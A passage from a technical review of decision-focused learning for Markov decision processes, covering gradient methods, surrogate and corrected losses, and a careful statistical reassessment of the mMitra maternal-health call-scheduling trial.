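$$\frac{dy^B_\theta}{d\theta} = -\big(H^B_\theta\big)^{-1}\left(\frac{\partial H^B_\theta}{\partial\theta}\, y^B_\theta\right).$$

The bracketed term is the immediate change in the flows between states, and the inverse matrix propagates this change through all later steps. In the clinic, a policy of treating leads to 1.087 discounted months of treatment per patient if the predicted recovery probability is 0.40. Raising the prediction to 0.41 lowers that figure by about 0.021.

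The basis matrix has one row and one column per state. The older method in Zhao and colleagues' comparison adds a quadratic term to the linear program and differentiates the new program's optimality conditions, which requires a matrix with one row and one column per state-action pair. In their inventory problem, with 36 stock levels and 31 possible order sizes, this matrix has 1,116 rows, while the basis matrix has 36.

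### No gradient when only the rewards are missing

The formula contains the derivative of $H_\theta$, and $H_\theta$ depends on the transitions but not on the rewards. If the predictor supplies only rewards, the derivative is zero and the learner gets no gradient from the exact plan. The grid world in the previous section was such a problem, and only the softmax made it trainable.

A common remedy is to add a small quadratic term to the planner's objective, so that the plan moves gradually from one corner to the next. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) shows that this often isn't enough. In its simplest example, the planner picks a number $w$ between 0 and 1 to minimize a cost of $c\,w$. The true $c$ is 4, so $w$ should be 0, but with a negative prediction the planner picks 1 and the regret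 is 4. Adding $3w^2$ to the objective makes the gradient nonzero for predictions between −6 and 0, but it is still zero at −7, which is even further from the truth. A stronger quadratic term widens the range with a nonzero gradient but also distorts the decision. The gradient of a softmax never reaches zero, but in the safe-or-risky choice it is only 0.07 at an estimate of 0, where the planner almost always takes the wrong action.

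Mandi and colleagues therefore recommend training on a surrogate loss, one that has a slope wherever the decision is wrong. The best-known surrogate is SPO+, which Elmachtoub and Grigas derived for problems with a linear objective. An MDP with known transitions and unknown rewards has this form. Let $y^*(r)$ be the best plan for rewards $r$. The gradient of the surrogate with respect to the predicted rewards $\hat r$ is

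$$2\,\big(y^*(2\hat r - r) - y^*(r)\big).$$

The planner thus solves the problem with distorted rewards, equal to twice the predicted rewards minus the true ones, and the learner compares the resulting plan with the truly best one. The learner lowers the predicted reward of actions that the distorted plan takes too often and raises that of actions it takes too rarely. Suppose the risky action is predicted to be worth 4.9 but is truly worth 6, and the safe action gives 5. The risky action's distorted value is $2 \times 4.9 - 6 = 3.8$, so the planner picks the safe action and the learner raises its prediction for the risky one. Training stops when that prediction reaches 5.5, where the distorted value equals 5. The prediction then exceeds the safe action's value by 0.5, half the true difference, whereas the softmax planner pushed the estimate as high as it could go.

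Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that SPO+ is convex in the predicted coefficients and, under mild conditions, statistically consistent with the decision error it replaces. It requires the true rewards for every training case and a solution to the planning problem at every training step. Mandi and colleagues reduced the computation by using another surrogate loss and an approximate solver built from neural-network operations. One of their tests was to find the shortest path across a grid, which is an MDP with deterministic transitions and unknown rewards. Their method had the second-lowest regret on this test, behind a version of SPO+, and took a third of the training time.

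### Gains that exist only in the predicted world

When the transitions are missing, the formula usually gives a nonzero gradient even though true regret is flat, because it differentiates a different quantity. That quantity is the natural score for a predicted plan, $r_{\text{true}}^\top y_\theta$, which multiplies the true rewards by the visits that would occur if the prediction were correct. Those predicted visits can change even when the policy stays the same, and the score can change with them.

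The table shows what this does in the clinic. The last column gives a corrected loss, explained below.

| Predicted recovery probability | Policy | True regret | Score with predicted visits | Corrected loss above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | wait | 0.46 | 7.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.35 | treat | 0 | 7.59 | 0.01 |
| 0.40 (true) | treat | 0 | 7.83 | 0 |
| 0.70 | treat | 0 | 8.63 | 0.07 |
| 1.00 | treat | 0 | 9.00 | 0.15 |

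No policy can earn more than 7.83 in the real clinic, but a prediction of 1.00 scores 9.00 because in the predicted world every treated patient is well after a month. A learner that maximizes this score will make its predictions more and more optimistic without changing what the clinic does. Zhao and colleagues describe the cause as infeasibility, meaning that the predicted occupancy measure satisfies the flow equations of the predicted MDP but violates those of the true one.

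The first row has a different problem, which is that the gradient is zero for exactly those predictions that lead to the wrong policy. The clinic waits for any prediction below 0.31, and the consequences of waiting don't depend on how well the treatment works. The exact formula carries no information about the transitions of actions that the plan leaves out. This matters less if one unknown number governs every transition, as customer demand does in the inventory problem.

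### The corrected loss

To remove the optimistic bias, Zhao and colleagues train on an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool for optimization under constraints. Let $e_\theta = H_{\text{true}}\,y_\theta - \gamma$ be the amounts by which the predicted visits violate the true flow equations. The loss is then

$$L = -\,r_{\text{true}}^\top y_\theta + e_\theta^\top \nu^* + \rho\,\|e_\theta\|^2.$$

The vector $\nu^*$ is the dual solution of the true linear program, which a standard solver returns along with the plan. In an MDP it has a simple meaning, because its entries are the optimal values $V^*(s)$ of the states. The first two terms therefore add up, apart from a constant, to

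$$\sum_{s,a} y_\theta(s,a)\,\big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the true value of taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The bracket is the true cost of a mistake, and the sum charges the plan for each mistake as often as the plan expects to make it. Optimism about the results of a correct action no longer earns anything. The last term penalizes predicted visits that couldn't occur in the true MDP, with a weight $\rho$.

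Both parts are at least zero, and both are zero only if the predicted occupancy measure is optimal in the true MDP. Zhao and colleagues conclude that for every $\rho > 0$ the true parameters are a global minimum of the loss. In the table, where $\rho$ is 1, the minimum is indeed at 0.40.

The guarantee only places the loss's minimum at the true parameters. Squared error has its minimum there too, and decision-focused learning is supposed to help when the predictor can't reach them. The guarantee doesn't determine how the loss ranks wrong predictions. With $\rho = 10$, the clinic's corrected loss is 1.46 at a prediction of 1.00 and 0.46 at a prediction of 0.20, so the learner would favor 0.20, which leads to the wrong policy. When Zhao and colleagues varied $\rho$ for the older method on the inventory problem, the regret fell from 15.6 at $\rho = 1$ to 12.6 at $\rho = 10{,}000$, then rose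 to 13.3 at $\rho = 100{,}000$.

The correction also requires the true transitions and optimal values of every training MDP. An inventory manager who can reconstruct past demand might have a close approximation of these. A tuberculosis programme with only patient records would first have to estimate the transitions, and the guarantee would then apply to the estimated transitions.

### Smoothing the jumps and shrinking the problem

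The corrected loss still jumps when the policy switches. Zhao and colleagues reduce the jumps with random row sketching. They replace the flow equations with random combinations of them, between a tenth and a fifth as many, and keep one equation that fixes the total number of visits. They solve this looser problem for eight random draws and average the solutions. The policy switches at different predictions in different draws, so the average tends to change in several small steps instead of one large one.

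With sketching, the true parameters are no longer guaranteed to minimize the loss, because even when the prediction is exactly right, the average of eight loosened solutions is generally not the optimal occupancy measure of the true MDP. Averaging a finite number of draws doesn't ensure smoothness either. After training, the planner solves the full problem without sketching.

State aggregation reduces the number of states in the planning problem. A table, trained together with the predictor, assigns each state to $M$ groups in varying proportions. The planner solves an MDP whose states are these groups, so the basis matrix has only $M$ rows. The method then maps the solution back to the original states.

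Directly projecting the flow equations onto overlapping groups of states doesn't produce a valid MDP, so Zhao and colleagues replace one block of the projected equations with a diagonal approximation. In an inventory test with 10 groups, the direct projection gave a regret of 24.1, and 61.8% of its training solutions described visits that no policy could produce in the reduced problem. The approximation lowered the regret to 15.0 and eliminated these impossible solutions. Assigning each state to a single group, which makes the projection exact but blocks the gradient, gave a regret of 63.0.

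### Inventory, cliff walking and CartPole

In the inventory problem, a shop must predict the average of a random demand and decide how much to order. With 36 states, training by differentiating the linear program took about an eighth as long as the older method. Decision-focused training improved only modestly on two-stage learning, which already did well. Zhao and colleagues also ran larger versions, and the results below are averages over 10 runs, with standard errors for regret.

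| Method | Regret, 51 states | Training time | Regret, 101 states | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 24.5 ± 4.6 | 68 s | 53.8 ± 7.7 | 227 s |
| Older method (quadratic) | 19.1 ± 2.2 | 3,649 s | 44.5 ± 5.8 | 34,791 s |
| Linear program | 23.1 ± 3.3 | 972 s | 40.7 ± 4.9 | 19,915 s |
| With sketching | 19.4 ± 2.4 | 898 s | 48.6 ± 5.7 | 13,791 s |
| With sketching and 30 groups | 19.2 ± 2.8 | 848 s | 39.2 ± 5.2 | 863 s |

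With 101 states, most of the speedup comes from aggregation. The version with 30 groups trained 40 times faster than the older method, while the linear program alone was less than twice as fast. Two-stage learning was still nearly four times faster than any of these. The differences in regret are harder to interpret because the errors are large. Sketching lowered average regret with 51 states and raised it with 101.

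Zhao and colleagues measured these speedups against a quadratic program they built to represent the older approach. They did not time the sampled Woodbury version from the previous section, which avoids inverting a matrix of that size.

The second problem is a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along the bottom edge. The penalty is 1 for each step and 50 for a fall. The short path along the cliff is fairly safe in clear weather, but a detour is often better on ice. The predictor has to infer the chance of slipping from weather features, which Zhao and colleagues deliberately made hard. One kind of ice has features centered on the same values as clear weather, and every test case has this kind of ice. In the training data, clear weather is 15 times as common as each kind of ice. The best decision-focused versions had lower regret than two-stage learning, though the plain linear program helped only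 a little.

The only exact figures for this problem come from an earlier configuration. Regret was 14.8 for two-stage learning, 9.5 for the older method and 7.2 for aggregation into 6 groups. The older method and aggregation both beat two-stage learning in all 10 runs. The features barely distinguish the test weather from clear weather, so the gain probably comes from more cautious plans rather than better recognition of ice.

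The methods differed most on CartPole, a standard control problem in which a cart must keep a pole upright. Average regret was about 45 for two-stage learning, 24 for the linear program, 10 for the older method, 9 with sketching, and 3 with a reduced problem of 90 learned features. The reduced version also trained 7.5 times faster than the older method.

However, this experiment did not compare two ways of predicting an MDP. CartPole has a continuous state, and the method estimates the linear program directly from recorded transitions, without a transition model. The "two-stage" baseline uses features trained to imitate the recorded actions and then frozen. Because the reward doesn't depend on the action, every version of the linear program also included a bonus for imitating those actions. Zhao and colleagues add that one of their estimates is inconsistent with the rest, which makes the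 program a heuristic. The result is good evidence for training features through the planner, but weaker evidence that training on decisions beats an accurate model. A conventional model-based learner earned less reward on CartPole, but it used different data and settings.

### Keeping the likelihood in the objective

POPCORN (Futoma et al., 2020) handles flat regions more simply. It maximizes the likelihood of the data plus $\lambda$ times the policy's estimated value, and the likelihood typically still has a slope where the value is flat. The model has hidden states because medical measurements don't fully reveal a patient's condition. For planning, POPCORN uses an approximate solver, modified so that every step is differentiable.

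The POPCORN paper shows the effect of its combined objective in a game with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agent can listen before it opens a door. Each time it listens, it gets a noisy signal about which door is safe and a more precise signal that has nothing to do with the doors. Explaining both signals takes four hidden states, but the model has only two, and maximum likelihood favors using them for the precise but useless signal. POPCORN learned better policies than two-stage training in this game and in variants with missing data or the wrong type of probability distribution. Training on value alone was noticeably less stable.

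Futoma and colleagues then applied the method to 10,142 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure. The model trained on value alone mispredicted blood pressure and urine output by several orders of magnitude. POPCORN with a small $\lambda$ often forecast about as well as the two-stage model, and its policies had higher estimated values. These were importance-sampling estimates, so the weaknesses from the previous section apply. To limit these weaknesses, Futoma and colleagues prohibited any treatment the doctors would have chosen with probability below 3%.

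### Scoring the value function instead of the policy

A planner's value function usually changes smoothly with the model, even where its best action stays the same. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues use this in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*. Their agent acts in the real environment and trains a value function on transitions generated by its model. It then measures that function's Bellman error on real transitions and adjusts the model to reduce it. This method needs neither the true parameters nor an off-policy estimate, but the agent must be free to experiment, which it would not be in a hospital.

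Like Wang and colleagues, they use implicit differentiation, but they substitute the identity for the matrix they would otherwise have to invert. They found no benefit from using the true inverse. The same shortcut did worse than two-stage learning in the snare problem of the previous section, so its success seems to depend on the problem.

On CartPole, Nikishin and colleagues limited the model's networks to a single hidden unit. In one run the agent still reached the maximum return of 500. Its model predicted an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions, and such models had a higher average prediction error than an untrained network. A model of the same size trained for accuracy used its capacity to model fluctuations in velocity, and the agent that used it did considerably worse.

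They also prove an error bound for the learned values that grows with $1/(1-\beta)$, while the usual bound for an accurate model grows with $1/(1-\beta)^2$. At a discount factor of $\beta = 0.99$, these factors are 100 and 10,000. These numbers overstate the difference, because the first bound starts from the Bellman error and the second from errors in rewards and transitions. Converting those errors into a worst-case Bellman error introduces the extra factor of $1/(1-\beta)$.

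### Learning the loss itself

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, avoid differentiating the planner. For each training case, they generate many predictions near the true parameters, run the planner on each and record how good the decision is. They then fit a simple convex function to these results, for instance a squared error with separate weights for each parameter and for over- and underestimates. They train the predictor on this function, without running the planner again.

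The most reliable version of the method scored 0.96, 0.91 and 0.33 on three allocation problems, on a scale where random predictions score 0 and perfect ones score 1. Two-stage learning scored −0.95, 0.48 and 0.32, and decision-focused learning with hand-designed smoothing scored 0.83, 0.85 and 0.35. The planner can run in parallel, and several predictors can share the learned losses.

The method's weak point is that it assumes predictions will be close to the truth. Shah and colleagues found that a learned loss could fit well on samples near the true parameters and still train a poor predictor. Decision quality depended on how well the loss fitted the predictions the model actually made, which may be far from those samples when the model is badly misspecified. The method also needs the true parameters, and none of the three test problems involved a sequence of decisions. In an MDP, each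 sample would require solving the predicted MDP and evaluating the resulting policy in the true one.

Later methods reduce the number of losses or solver runs. *Locally Convex Global Loss Network for Decision-Focused Learning* (2024) learns one loss for all cases instead of one per case. *TaskMet* (2023) learns how to weight the prediction errors, but this training can be unstable, and the paper leaves long-horizon planning to future work. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) runs the solver only occasionally and, between runs, trains on ordinary prediction targets adjusted with the dual solution. On two classes of problems, it matched or beat leading methods with far fewer solver runs.

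*DT²* trains a simulator to rank a given set of candidate policies correctly, so training doesn't require a search for an optimal policy. The method places few restrictions on the policies or the simulator. It suits a hospital choosing among a few treatment protocols, but it gives no assurance about policies outside the set.

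## Has decision-focused learning improved outcomes in a field trial?

Nearly all the results so far come from simulations or old records. The main exception is mMitra, a phone service for mothers in India, where researchers tested decision-focused learning in a randomized trial and then put it into routine use. ARMMAN, a non-profit that works to reduce deaths among mothers and newborns, runs the service. mMitra sends free automated voice messages every week to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Many gradually stop listening, and 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a woman back, but the health workers have time for only a few hundred calls a week.

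### Many small MDPs under one budget

A restless bandit is a model of this kind of problem. It consists of $N$ separate MDPs, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and a planner who can act on at most $K$ of them at each step. The arms are "restless" because their states change even when the planner leaves them alone. In mMitra each woman is an arm with two states. She is engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. An engaged week earns a reward of 1 and any other week earns 0. (Later work on learning the reward for the same programme comes up below.)

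For each woman, the planner needs the probability that she will be engaged next week from each of the two states, with and without a call. A neural network predicts these four missing parameters from what she told ARMMAN when she enrolled, such as her age, income, education, language and stage of pregnancy.

Because the weekly call budget is shared, the planner cannot plan for each woman separately, and the joint problem for 639 women has $2^{639}$ states. Planners therefore usually rely on a heuristic, the Whittle index. Suppose the planner received a payment $m$ for every week it did not call a certain woman. Her index is the smallest $m$ at which not calling her is as good as calling her. Each week the planner calls the $K$ women with the highest indices.

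For example, take two women who have both stopped listening. Woman A starts again within a week with probability 0.1 if nobody calls and 0.3 if somebody does. For woman B the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7. Once engaged, either woman stays engaged with probability 0.9, with or without a call. Write $a$ and $b$ for the probabilities of return without and with a call, and $V_0$ and $V_1$ for the values of the two states. When $m$ equals the index of the disengaged state, the following equations hold:

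$$V_1 = m + 1 + \beta(0.9V_1 + 0.1V_0),$$
$$V_0 = m + \beta(aV_1 + (1-a)V_0),$$
$$V_0 = \beta(bV_1 + (1-b)V_0).$$

The last two give the value of not calling and of calling a disengaged woman, which the payment makes equal. Solving for the payment gives

$$m = \frac{\beta(b-a)}{1-\beta(0.9-a)}.$$

With a discount factor of $\beta = 0.9$, the index is 0.64 for woman A and 0.28 for woman B. A call raises each woman's chance of return by 0.2, but woman B would probably come back soon anyway, so the planner should call woman A first.

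### Differentiating through the index

Software usually finds the index by trying different payments until the two actions tie, and this search has no useful derivative. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) observed in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that the result satisfies a system of linear equations like the three above. For an arm with $M$ states, each state has one equation for its best action, and the state whose index the planner wants has a second because both actions are equally good there. This gives $M+1$ equations in $M+1$ unknowns: the values of the states and the payment. The predicted probabilities are coefficients in these equations, so implicit differentiation gives the change in the index when a probability changes. If the predicted response of woman A to a call rises from 0.30 to 0.31, her index rises by about 0.032.

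The choice of the $K$ highest indices can still change abruptly when the indices change slightly, so during training Wang and colleagues replace it with a soft version in which each woman's probability of getting a call changes smoothly with the indices. The derivatives of the index and of this soft choice together give the middle factor of the earlier chain rule, and the score is again an off-policy estimate.

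Each woman's index depends only on her own four probabilities, so the learner inverts many tiny matrices (3 by 3 in mMitra) instead of one large one. The work per training step is proportional to $N M^{\omega+1}$, where $\omega$ is the exponent for matrix inversion and lies between 2 and 3, so it grows linearly with the number of women. Differentiating through the joint MDP takes work proportional to $M^{\omega N}$, which grows exponentially with the number of women. In a timing test with two-state arms, earlier decision-focused methods for MDPs were about 100 times slower at 20 arms and failed at 30.

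### Results on recorded data

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on records from 7,668 women whom health workers had called in a fixed rotation over seven weeks. They divided the women into 12 groups of 639, used eight for training, one for validation and three for testing, and allowed 18 calls a week. According to the off-policy estimate, a two-stage planner's 126 calls led to about 15 more messages heard than no calls, and random calls had about the same effect. The decision-focused planner led to about 50 more messages heard than no calls, a statistically significant improvement over two-stage learning. It chose women who were on average 17 weeks pregnant when they enrolled, compared with 24 weeks for the two-stage planner.

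ARMMAN has only one record of each group of women, and with a single record the weighted average from the section on off-policy evaluation becomes $r\rho/\rho = r$, so every policy gets the same score. The researchers therefore cut each woman's record into one-week pieces and treated them as separate records. This is valid if the mix of engaged and disengaged women stays about the same from week to week, which they argue is nearly true some weeks after enrollment. But this method can't attribute listening in later weeks to an earlier call, and such lasting effects are one reason to plan ahead. The decision-focused planner also did better in a second evaluation, which used a simulator built from the same data.

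The advantage shrank in synthetic problems with more recorded trajectories. Wang and colleagues conclude that two-stage learning may be enough when data are plentiful.

### The 2022 trial

In *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues then compared the two kinds of training in the field. They trained both models on five weeks of records from 19,000 women, collected between January and May 2022. The models had the same architecture and differed only in their training objective. The researchers enrolled 9,000 other women who had registered between April and June and divided them into three groups of 3,000 with similar backgrounds and initial engagement. The decision-focused model scheduled health workers' calls to one group, the two-stage model scheduled calls to another, and the third group got no calls. Health workers called 300 women a week in each treated group for six weeks, and the researchers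 tracked all three groups for four more weeks. All 9,000 women continued to get the automated messages.

The main outcome was the cumulative engagement drop, which is the number of later weeks in which women who were engaged at the start were disengaged, minus the number in which women who were disengaged at the start were engaged. The group without calls had a cumulative drop of 1,765, or about 0.6 per woman.

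| Group, compared with no calls | Drops prevented | Reduction | Regression coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused | 560 | 31% | 0.19 | 0.024 |
| Two-stage | 181 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The coefficient is the average number of drops prevented per woman in the group, after adjusting for differences in background. It matches the raw totals, since 560 divided by 3,000 is 0.19 and 181 divided by 3,000 is 0.06.

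This is good evidence that calls scheduled by the decision-focused model kept more women listening than no calls did. Some later accounts claim more. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective chapter on the whole project, states that the decision-focused group prevented "560 more engagement drops compared to the TS [two-stage] group". In the original report, 560 is the difference from no calls, which makes the gap between the two methods 379. The chapter's figure of 31% also fits only the comparison with no calls. ARMMAN's website describes the trial as proof that decision-focused learning outperforms the two-stage approach.

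### Did it beat two-stage learning?

The decision-focused model had a significant effect and the two-stage model did not, but this doesn't establish that the decision-focused model was better. The p-value of 0.48 for the two-stage calls means that the data are compatible with no effect, but also with a substantial one. Comparing the methods requires an estimate of the difference between their effects and the uncertainty of that estimate.

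The published figures allow a rough comparison of the two methods. A coefficient of 0.19 with a p-value of 0.024 implies a standard error of about 0.085, and the two-stage figures imply nearly the same. The three groups are equally large, so a direct comparison of the two treated groups should have a similar standard error. The difference between their coefficients is 0.13, or about 1.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.13 and a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.30 drops per woman. The result favors decision-focused learning but doesn't rule out that the two methods are equally good. If the true difference is 0.13, a trial analyzed this way would need about 10,000 women per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

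Published figures from an earlier pilot of the two-stage method, with 23,003 women, show the same pattern. According to the 2026 chapter by Verma and colleagues, the two-stage method reduced drops by 32% compared with no calls ($p = 0.044$), and calling women in a fixed rotation reduced them by 5% ($p = 0.74$). The p-value for the direct comparison between the two-stage method and the rotation was 0.098.

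The pilot gives another reason for caution. The two-stage method cut drops by 32% there but by only 10% in the 2022 trial. Some difference is expected because the trials had different dates, participants and shares of women called, but this gap was as large as the gap between the two kinds of training in 2022.

Verma and colleagues compared the two methods directly on other outcomes. They measured how much women's listening changed between the two weeks before a live call and the two weeks after it. After the call, women in the decision-focused group listened to an automated message for 17 seconds longer on average, and women in the two-stage group for 7 seconds longer. The average number of messages they listened to for more than 30 seconds rose by 0.094 in the decision-focused group and 0.009 in the two-stage group. The decision-focused group did better on all four measures of this kind,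 with p-values below 0.05.

These tests are inconclusive because the two models chose different women. Someone like woman B in the example above has an even chance of returning without a call, but a before-and-after comparison of her listening would count her return as an effect of the call. If one model chose more women who were about to return anyway, its calls would look more effective. Ruling this out requires a comparison with similar women who got no call.

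### How to evaluate a ranking policy

Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) made that comparison and addressed a problem the original researchers had acknowledged. Standard tests assume that participants' outcomes are independent, but under a fixed budget, whether a woman gets a call depends on who else is in her group. Boehmer and colleagues proved that the usual estimate, the difference between group averages, still follows a normal distribution when groups are large. In three simulated settings, its 95% intervals contained the true effect in 94.6% to 95.6% of trials. But when the estimate was adjusted for background, as in the 2022 analysis, coverage was off by about 10 percentage points in one simulator.

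The bigger weakness of the usual estimate is noise. In the 2022 trial, 1,200 of the 3,000 women in each treated group never got a call, but random variation in their outcomes still affected the average. In *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*, Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023) point out that people whom two policies treat alike also add noise to a comparison of those policies. Each 2022 model chose 60% of its group, so the two would have agreed to call at least a fifth of the women in any group, and probably many more. Mate and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over swaps of participants between groups that would have left every allocation unchanged. When they applied this to the pilot, their estimate of drops prevented rose from 622 to 815. They did not reanalyze the 2022 trial.

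Boehmer and colleagues used what they call the subgroup estimator. They ran each model on the group that received no calls to identify the women it would have chosen for calls, then compared them with the women it chose in its own group. The estimator excludes women the model would have passed over. In simulations, this made the confidence intervals about a third as wide.

The reanalysis supports the original result without making it much stronger. Over the original ten weeks, the lower end of the interval for the decision-focused calls was around zero with every estimator, with or without adjustment for background. The reanalysis did not establish a positive average effect for the two-stage calls. The evidence was clearer for women called early, when calls were still going to those each model ranked highest. The decision-focused calls had a significant effect among women called in the first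 week, and also among those called in the first two, three, four or five weeks. With the adjustment for background, the early two-stage calls had a significant effect too, so the two-stage model did not fail entirely, despite its original p-value of 0.48.

When Boehmer and colleagues followed the women for 25 weeks instead of ten, the estimated effects grew, which suggests that a single call can affect listening for months. They also give a formula for a confidence interval on the difference between two policies, but it assumes a separate trial for each policy, and the 2022 groups shared one control group. The results they report for the trial are comparisons with making no calls. In the later version of their paper, *Evaluating Index-based Treatment Allocation in Underresourced Communities*, they present the reanalysis as the first reliable proof that the deployed method benefits the programme.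 The evidence supports this claim about the calls the method schedules better than it supports a claim about how to train the model.

### What the two models got wrong

After the trial, Verma and colleagues estimated each woman's transition probabilities from her behavior during the study and compared these estimates with the predictions. They also computed which women should have been at the top of the list.

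| Measure | Decision-focused | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, all women | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Mean absolute error, true top group | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Negative log-likelihood, all women | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Negative log-likelihood, true top group | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Share of chosen women who were in the true top group | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Rank correlation with the true indices | 0.30 | 0.18 |

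The decision-focused model predicted women's behavior less accurately overall but was better at finding the women for whom a call would matter most. However, it was barely more accurate within the top group, and an average error of 0.35 in a probability is large. In the advertising experiment of Wilder and colleagues, the predictions were also far off but in nearly the right order.

The decision-focused model's predicted indices also formed two separate clusters, while the two-stage model's formed one. Verma and colleagues take this as a sign that the decision-focused model had learned to distinguish women to call from women to leave alone. The separation may partly be exaggeration, as in the safe-or-risky example.

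The "true" values in this comparison are uncertain. A woman got at most one call during the trial, so her record contains at most one response to a call, and 40% of the women in each treated group have none. With records this short, some women will be among those with the highest computed indices by luck. This adds noise to both models' scores but doesn't obviously favor either one, so the difference between 0.41 and 0.22 is still evidence about how the models ranked women. It is weaker evidence about why the outcomes differed, since that difference may be partly chance.

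### Routine use

ARMMAN began using a restless-bandit system called SAHELI in April 2022, at first with two-stage training, and switched to the decision-focused version after the trial. Every week SAHELI ranks the women and saves the list to ARMMAN's database, and a mobile app distributes the calls among health workers according to their availability. Verma and colleagues report in the 2026 chapter that SAHELI served more than 350,000 mothers. *Efficient Public Health Intervention Planning Using Decomposition-Based Decision-Focused Learning* (Shah, Suggala and colleagues, 2024) reports that the decision-focused version had served about 250,000 at the time of writing. Neither figure measures how much the calls helped.

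Training was still slow at this scale. The time needed to differentiate the indices grows only linearly with the number of women, but scoring a policy requires knowing whom it will call, which depends on the states of all the women at once. The version that Shah and colleagues wanted to improve therefore simulated the whole programme many times at every training step. Replacing the weekly limit on calls with a limit on the expected number of calls over time avoids these simulations, because each woman then has her own small policy, whose value can be computed exactly from a few equations.

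But if the planner checks this looser limit against its own predictions, the learner can obtain extra calls by predicting that people need few of them, much as the learner in the clinic example gained from predicting that every treatment works. Suppose the model predicts that a woman will stay engaged forever after a single call, so the planner budgets for one. If she never responds, the policy calls her every week, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it uses ten discounted calls where the budget allowed one. (The paper divides by the weekly budget instead of the total and gets a factor of 100.) Shah and colleagues proved that the true transition probabilities may then fail to give the best score. They prevent this by requiring the policy to stay within budget under the true probabilities, which guarantees that a perfect prediction is again optimal. Their method produced better models than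 the deployed one and ran up to 500 times faster, cutting training from more than a day to minutes.

### From listening to health

Because listening to messages is only a means to better health, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, tested whether live calls changed what mothers knew and did. They randomly assigned 34,453 women, in three cohorts by enrollment date, to a group with live calls scheduled by the decision-focused model or a group without live calls. As in the method of Boehmer and colleagues, they also recorded whom the model would have chosen in the group without calls. After the births, interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in surveyed about 1,550 of the women the model had selected from both groups.

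The study compared making calls with making no calls. It had no two-stage group, so it can't show whether decision-focused training affected health differently from two-stage training.

For the first two cohorts, the researchers highlight three results:

| Survey question | No calls | Calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
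| Baby's weight at birth was 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three as statistically significant, though the result for iron misses the usual threshold of 0.05. They list 22 questions, and most of the others show no clear difference. If the calls had no effect on any of the 22, about one p-value would still fall below 0.05 by chance. A standard correction for that many tests would require a p-value of about 0.002, which none of the three reaches. The third cohort showed no significant difference. The researchers attribute this to its members already listening more, which is plausible, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

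They also interpret the birth-weight question as a test of whether a mother knows her baby's weight, but 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew it. The groups differed in how many mothers reported a weight of at least 2.5 kg, the usual cutoff for low birth weight. If that difference is real, it would be a difference in the babies' health, which is more important than a gain in knowledge.

However, the two groups may not have been fully comparable. In the group with calls, the survey included only women who had answered the health worker's call, which was 3,469 of the 4,495 the model had chosen. The group without calls was not filtered this way. People who pick up the phone may differ from those who don't, and the researchers matched women on their Whittle index, which can only correct for differences that the index captures. The effect on listening was more consistent, since calls were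 associated with more listening in every cohort, including the third. Listening fell by 8.5% in the group without calls and rose by 3.6% among women who got a call.

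## Which errors in an environment model can be ignored, and what happens when the goal changes?

In the mMitra trial, the decision-focused model predicted women's behavior less accurately than the two-stage model but ranked the women better. Researchers have studied the same mismatch in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Some of this research is about which errors a planner can safely ignore, and the answer depends on the goal.

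### Likelihood and reward can come apart

Agents of this kind usually rely on two-stage learning. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "objective mismatch" for the problem that a model with higher likelihood does not reliably lead to higher reward.

One study trained 1,000 models of CartPole and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and compared each model's likelihood with the reward it led to. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend on data spread over the whole state space.

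Lambert and colleagues then took a CartPole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward but not the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The experiment shows that a likelihood score can't rule out a bad model. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one, because they searched for a bad model on purpose.

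As a remedy, they gave more weight to data near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance.

### An error that costs nothing

Three years earlier, Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed a loss based on what the planner does with a prediction. A planner that works with a value function $V$ uses the predicted distribution over next states only to compute an average, the expected value of the next state. The value-aware loss is the squared error in that average,

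$$\ell(s,a) = \Big|\sum_{s'} \big[P^*(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\,V(s')\Big|^2,$$

averaged over the states and actions in the data. Here $P^*$ is the true transition function and $\hat P$ the model.

Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs for a severe infection. A month later the patient will be cured, cured but with hearing loss, or still ill. The goal is only to cure the infection, so both kinds of cure are worth 10 and continued illness is worth 0. The doctor knows that drug B cures without side effects with probability 0.7, so its expected value is 7. The doctor has to predict the effects of drug A, and the table compares two wrong models of these effects with the truth.

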